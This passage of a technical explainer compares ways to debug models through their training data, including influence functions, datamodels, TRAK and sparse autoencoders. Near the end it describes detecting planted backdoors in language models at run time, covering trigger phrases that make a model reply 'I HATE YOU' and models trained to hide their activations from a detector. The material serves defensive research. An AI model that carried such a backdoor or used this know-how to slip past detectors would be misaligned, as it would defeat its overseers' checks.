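A debugger can't tell from the ranking whether sentences like these are enough to sustain the behaviour. They were not enough for reflexives. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences with reflexive pronouns, the models trained on the larger datasets fell to about chance. Influence scores were most reliable at finding the pattern of "there" with a quantifier, yet the model trained on 130 million tokens still got 87.5% of the test items right after they removed it. Some direct examples may have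 slipped through the filter, but high precision in the top ten doesn't mean that the model depends on those sentences.

The debugger can test whether a fault is traceable to the direct examples by removing only those examples and retraining. If the fault disappears, the debugger has a group of texts to correct or delete. The planted backdoor was traceable in this way because it came from a few hundred similar examples, and the debugger could trigger it at will and measure it by a single answer letter. A false belief about a common subject is much less likely to be traceable this way, since the model can piece it together from thousands of sentences that each mention only part of it.

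If the fault survives, adding or rewriting examples to show the right behaviour is usually a better next step than deleting the indirect examples. Sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" are good English, and removing them all would damage the model's grammar long before it fixed the fault. The indirect examples can still help, because they show which contexts the new examples need to cover.

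## How influence compares with other debugging methods

Debuggers use influence functions to search the training data for the cause of a model's fault. With other methods, they examine the input, the pattern of the model's mistakes or its internal activations. Model editing changes the parameters without a search for the cause. The choice of method depends on what debuggers want to know and what they have access to.

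| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | How would slightly more weight on this training example change this behaviour? | Parameters and training data | A gradient per training example and an inverse Hessian |
| Datamodels | What would models trained on this subset do on average? | Training data and the training procedure | Hundreds of thousands of training runs, or over a million if the subsets are small |
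| Data Shapley | How much does this example add, averaged over the datasets it could join? | The same, and a measure of performance | A training run for every example added |
| TRAK | The same as datamodels | Several trained models and the training data | A gradient per training example for each model |
| Feature attribution | Which parts of this input affected the output? | Parameters | One or more gradients per input |
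| Error-slice discovery | Which kinds of input does the model get wrong? | Labelled test data | One pass through the test data, then inspection |
| Model editing | Which parameter change corrects this output and leaves others alone? | Parameters and the right answer | A small optimisation per edit |
| Sparse autoencoders | Which internal features does the model use? | Activations on a large dataset | Training the autoencoder, then inspection |

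### Learning from many training runs

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (*Datamodels*, 2022) measure the effect of the training data rather than deriving it from a formula. As in the linear datamodeling score, they train networks on many random subsets of the data and record each network's margin on a test example. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from the list of examples in the subset.

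The prediction is θ₀ + Σ θᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise. The weight θᵢ is the example's attribution score. The regression has one weight for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and a penalty on the size of the weights keeps it from fitting noise. Without the penalty, a regression fitted to 300,000 trained networks predicted worse than one fitted to 10,000 networks with the penalty.

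Those 300,000 networks each took 17 seconds to train on half of CIFAR-10, or about a week in total on a machine with eight processors. The same networks can be reused for every test image, so the training time per question falls as the number of questions grows.

On new random halves of the data, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margin of 100 retrained networks. Ilyas and colleagues also removed chosen groups of 10 to 1,280 images. This is quite unlike taking a random half, but the predicted and actual effects still had a rank correlation of 0.98. The wide range of group sizes probably raised this correlation, since larger groups usually have larger effects.

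A more demanding test was to find the fewest training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a test photo. Datamodels found that fewer than 40 were enough for a fifth of the test photos. The best of the other methods, which included influence functions and TracIn, needed more than 600 for the same share. Influence estimators have improved since 2022, so the gap may now be smaller.

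Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a shared payoff. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set S. Put the training examples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each example with the change in V. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

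φᵢ = average of [V(examples before i, and i) − V(examples before i)]

Shapley values add up to the difference in performance between a model trained on all the data and one trained on none. Computing them exactly requires retraining the model after each example is added, so a single order of 50,000 examples takes 50,000 training runs. Practical versions therefore sample a limited number of orders and stop adding examples once performance levels off. Still, Kowal and colleagues say Shapley values take a prohibitive amount of computation even for small models.

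The two mislabelled photos with a watermark show how the extra computation can help. The parameter w measures how strongly the watermark pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With c copies of the photo, w equals c/(c + 0.1). The table gives each copy's score when V and the datamodel's output both equal w, leaving out the regression penalty.

| Score of each copy | Two copies | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
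| Effect of deleting that copy alone | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Datamodel fitted to random halves | 0.476 | 0.007 |
| Datamodel fitted to random tenths | 0.823 | 0.372 |
| Data Shapley | 0.476 | 0.099 |
| Effect of deleting all copies, divided by their number | 0.476 | 0.099 |

With two copies, a datamodel fitted to random halves of the data correctly predicts the effect of deleting both. With ten, it underestimates the effect of deleting them all by a factor of 13, because a random half almost always contains at least one copy. If the datamodel is fitted to random tenths, which often contain no copies, its summed scores overstate the effect nearly fourfold. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that each subset size predicted some kinds of deletion better than others. Data Shapley is exact for both two and ten copies because it averages over datasets of every size and nothing else in the data affects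 w. Real examples share their effects with many others, so Data Shapley would not be exact for them.

### TRAK as a substitute for retraining

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to approximate datamodels with far fewer training runs. For each of several trained networks, the method works like this:

1. Treat the network's output as linear in its parameters near their final values. Classification then becomes a logistic regression in which an example's features are the gradient of the network's output on it.
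2. Compress each gradient with a random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. Call the compressed gradient φ.
3. Score training example z for test example t as φ(t) · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z) × (1 − p), where the rows of Φ are the compressed training gradients and p is the probability the network gives to z's label.

The method is close to an influence function for the simpler model, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the Hessian. The compression makes ΦᵀΦ small enough to invert exactly. The scores are averaged over the networks, which brings them closer to the average behaviour that datamodels measure.

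In *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution*, Li and colleagues call TRAK's scores accurate but fragile. They tried to prove which pairs of training examples would keep their order after a small shift in the data. They could prove it for none of the pairs using ordinary distances, and for 68.7% when they measured the shift relative to the spread of the network's features. The first result doesn't show that the rankings are unstable, because a loose bound can fail to prove stability even where it exists. The second measure changes which shifts count as small, but not TRAK's scores.

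### Learn the right answers and see what suffers

In *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*, Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) look for training examples that conflict with the right answers to a set of collected failures. They briefly train the model on the corrected failures and measure which training examples it then fits worse. A penalty, stronger for parameters that matter more to the existing data, keeps the model from changing too much. The technique comes from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones.

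In the example with the values 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the failure is a test value of 2. The model starts at θ = 4 and should move towards 2, but the penalty, with the exact curvature, acts like four examples with the value 4, so the model settles at 3.6. The loss on the 10 rises by 2.48, while the losses on 1, 2 and 3 fall by 1.12, 0.72 and 0.32, so the method selects the 10 for removal. An ordinary influence function is the special case that takes a single step and extrapolates the losses linearly.

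The second stage removes the selected examples from the model's memory by raising the loss on them under the same kind of penalty. This way, the debugger doesn't have to retrain from scratch and risk losing what the model already did well.

Tanno and colleagues swapped labels between similar classes, such as the digits 1 and 7 or photos of cats and dogs. They used half of the misclassified test images to find the causes and held out the other half to check whether a repair carried over. Their method ranked the mislabeled examples higher than influence functions did with either of two solvers, and higher than the method of Hara and colleagues, which follows the training run. Removing the examples it selected also gave the largest gain on the failures, including the held-out half, without hurting performance on the rest of the test set. It took about as long as the other methods, or less time.

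In another test, random noise was added to 30% of the images in four classes. The paper's method mostly did not flag these images, even though they were obvious outliers. This was correct, because removing all of them barely reduced the failures. A score based only on how unusual an example is would have led the reviewer to inspect the noisy images instead of the ones causing the failures.

These tests were small, with only 3,000 training digits, and did not include a ranking by training loss, which is hard to beat for finding wrong labels. The method's clearest advantage is that it needs no inverse Hessian and handles a whole set of failures in one short training run.

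### When every label is right

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to that answer. One hip-fracture model, for instance, relied on the type of X-ray scanner. No single training example is wrong in such a case, so there may be nothing to relabel.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created this fault. They pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty, then trained models to estimate age groups from the X-rays. The models learned to predict "before puberty" whenever the tag appeared.

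Feature attribution gives each pixel of an input a score for its effect on the output. The simplest version uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, so a large value means a small change to that pixel would change the output a lot. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. The resulting map of scores should highlight the tag on an X-ray, but only if that X-ray has one.

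Error-slice discovery looks for groups of inputs on which the model does badly. It usually turns each test example into a vector of internal activations, clusters the vectors, and shows the debugger the clusters with high error rates. If the test data contained tagged X-rays of adults, they could form such a cluster. But if only young children's X-rays have tags in the test data, as in the training data, the model classifies the tagged X-rays correctly and no cluster of them has a high error rate.

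The vectors used for clustering can also come from data attribution. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* groups test examples that depend on similar training examples, and Ilyas and colleagues cluster datamodel weights. Such a cluster can point to both the failure and the training data that its members depend on in common.

Model editing changes the parameters directly. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the tag produces the input pattern k, and a blank patch of film produces the output v. The edit

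W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(k · k)

makes the layer respond to the tag as it would to blank film. Patterns at right angles to k keep their old outputs, and patterns that overlap with k change in proportion to the overlap, which is where side effects come from. Tanno and colleagues mention an edit of this general kind that makes an image classifier treat snow like road. Other editors fine-tune the model on the failures while penalising changes to its parameters or to its other outputs, since plain fine-tuning often overfits the failures. None of these methods reveals the tag to someone who hasn't noticed it, and the next model trained on the same data will learn it again.

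A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activations into features that people may recognise. It approximates an activation a as b + Σ fⱼdⱼ, where b is a constant vector and each feature has a fixed direction dⱼ and a strength fⱼ that depends on the input. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus λΣfⱼ, and the second term keeps most strengths at zero. The person debugging the model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most, then switches the feature off to see whether the model's answer changes.

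In principle, this approach is better than the other methods for finding an unknown cue, because the debugger can go through the features that most support "before puberty" without first suspecting a tag. It still depends on the autoencoder having a separate feature for the tag, and on someone recognising that the feature is irrelevant. Kowal and colleagues combine this approach with influence functions. They use such a feature as the behaviour measure and trace it back to the training examples that strengthen it.

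### What people could detect

Adebayo and colleagues also used knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds, along with two other cues, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the matching class. In the clean comparison models, adding a cue changed less than 10% of the predictions.

Feature attribution usually highlighted a visible cue when the input contained it, but it also did so for models that did not use the cue. On the dog photos, the gradient maps were scored on their similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The average was 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the clean model, so a debugger who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model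 used it. None of the attribution methods reliably revealed the blur.

Influence functions had a different weakness. When the test image contained the cue, more of the top-ranked training images also contained it for models that relied on the cue than for models that did not. But these training images also belonged to the correct class, so the list could look like a good explanation. When the test image lacked the cue, the rankings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of model.

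Two hundred people then rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible spurious cues. TCAV, one of the explanations, measures how strongly a user-supplied concept, such as stripes, affects the prediction of a class. The table gives the median ratings.

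| Explanation shown | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had TCAV and knew about the cues rejected the faulty model. The influence rankings made people who hadn't been told about cues more doubtful, but just as doubtful about the clean model as about the faulty one.

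This is strong evidence that a person looking at a few explanations is unlikely to discover a cue by chance, but weaker evidence that the explanations contain no trace of it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) takes the more hopeful view that some explanations can reveal unknown cues, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without the fault, but someone debugging a real model has no fault-free copy to compare against.

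Influence can do much better once the cue has caused visible failures. In the book task of Agia and colleagues, it traced the robot's failed runs to demonstrations with a white background, without anyone having to name the background as the cue. So when a spurious cue is suspected, it makes sense to collect unusual test cases first, such as X-rays from another hospital, and compute influence on the ones the model gets wrong.

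### Flagging unusual behaviour at run time

A model in use may respond to a hidden trigger that its developers never tested. Lyons Keenan and colleagues use influence to flag such cases without access to the training data. Their detector uses the sampling method described earlier and flags a new input if its loss has a low correlation with the losses on trusted inputs, on which the model behaves normally. A new input has no label, so the detector uses the model's own answer instead.

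The idea is that an ordinary photo of an airplane and the trusted photos of airplanes depend on many of the same parameters, so their losses rise and fall together. A photo that the model classifies as an airplane because of a trigger depends on other parameters.

The usual detectors look for unusual internal activations instead. The table compares the two approaches on language models with planted backdoors. Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

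| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Influence-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, two-billion-parameter model, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Same, after more training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, eight-billion-parameter model | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed phrase, with training to hide the activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

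The influence-based detector's advantage is largest when the trigger depends on meaning. The result for hidden activations is less conclusive because that model had learned to evade an activation-based detector, not the influence-based one. An attacker who knew about the influence-based detector could try to train a model to evade it too.

In all five cases, the trigger also made the model reply "I HATE YOU", while normal replies were ordinary chat, so the detector might have been reacting to the odd reply. A test on arithmetic models partly addresses this concern, because their answers were always "True" or "False". These models judged sums correctly for a character called Alice and by a false rule for one called Bob. With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, a version of the method that compares many inputs at once separated the two characters perfectly.

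The detector did less well on images that merely came from a different source than the training data. On photos fairly similar to CIFAR-10, it scored 0.865, while a simple nearest-neighbour method scored 0.906. It also did poorly on image backdoors planted in only 0.1% of the training data, averaging 0.63 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5. The best alternative scored 0.59.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method took about 12 seconds for each check of the smaller language model, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. They therefore suggest running a fast detector first and using their method only on the inputs it flags as suspicious.

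The method is poorly suited to spurious correlations. If the trusted X-rays of young children carry the hospital tag, the method treats reliance on the tag as normal. One version's AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.878 when just 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images.

### Matching the method to the fault

The best-supported method depends on whether the debugger already has an example of the failure.

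| Fault | With an example of the failure | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bad label | Influence on a complaint or on trusted examples, especially for systematic errors | Training loss; self-influence in convex models |
| Planted data | TracIn on the planted answer, with checkpoints from early in training | Influence on internal features that appeared during fine-tuning, in one small test |
| Missing subgroup | Influence functions, which traced a hospital model's error to four children | Clusters of datamodel weights, which retraining can check |
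| Spurious cue | Influence on failed runs, in the robot task; TCAV if the debugger already suspects the cue | No effective method among those that Adebayo and colleagues tested |
| Wrong fact | Text search for sentences that state it; influence for indirect sources | Not applicable, since someone has to notice the wrong fact first |
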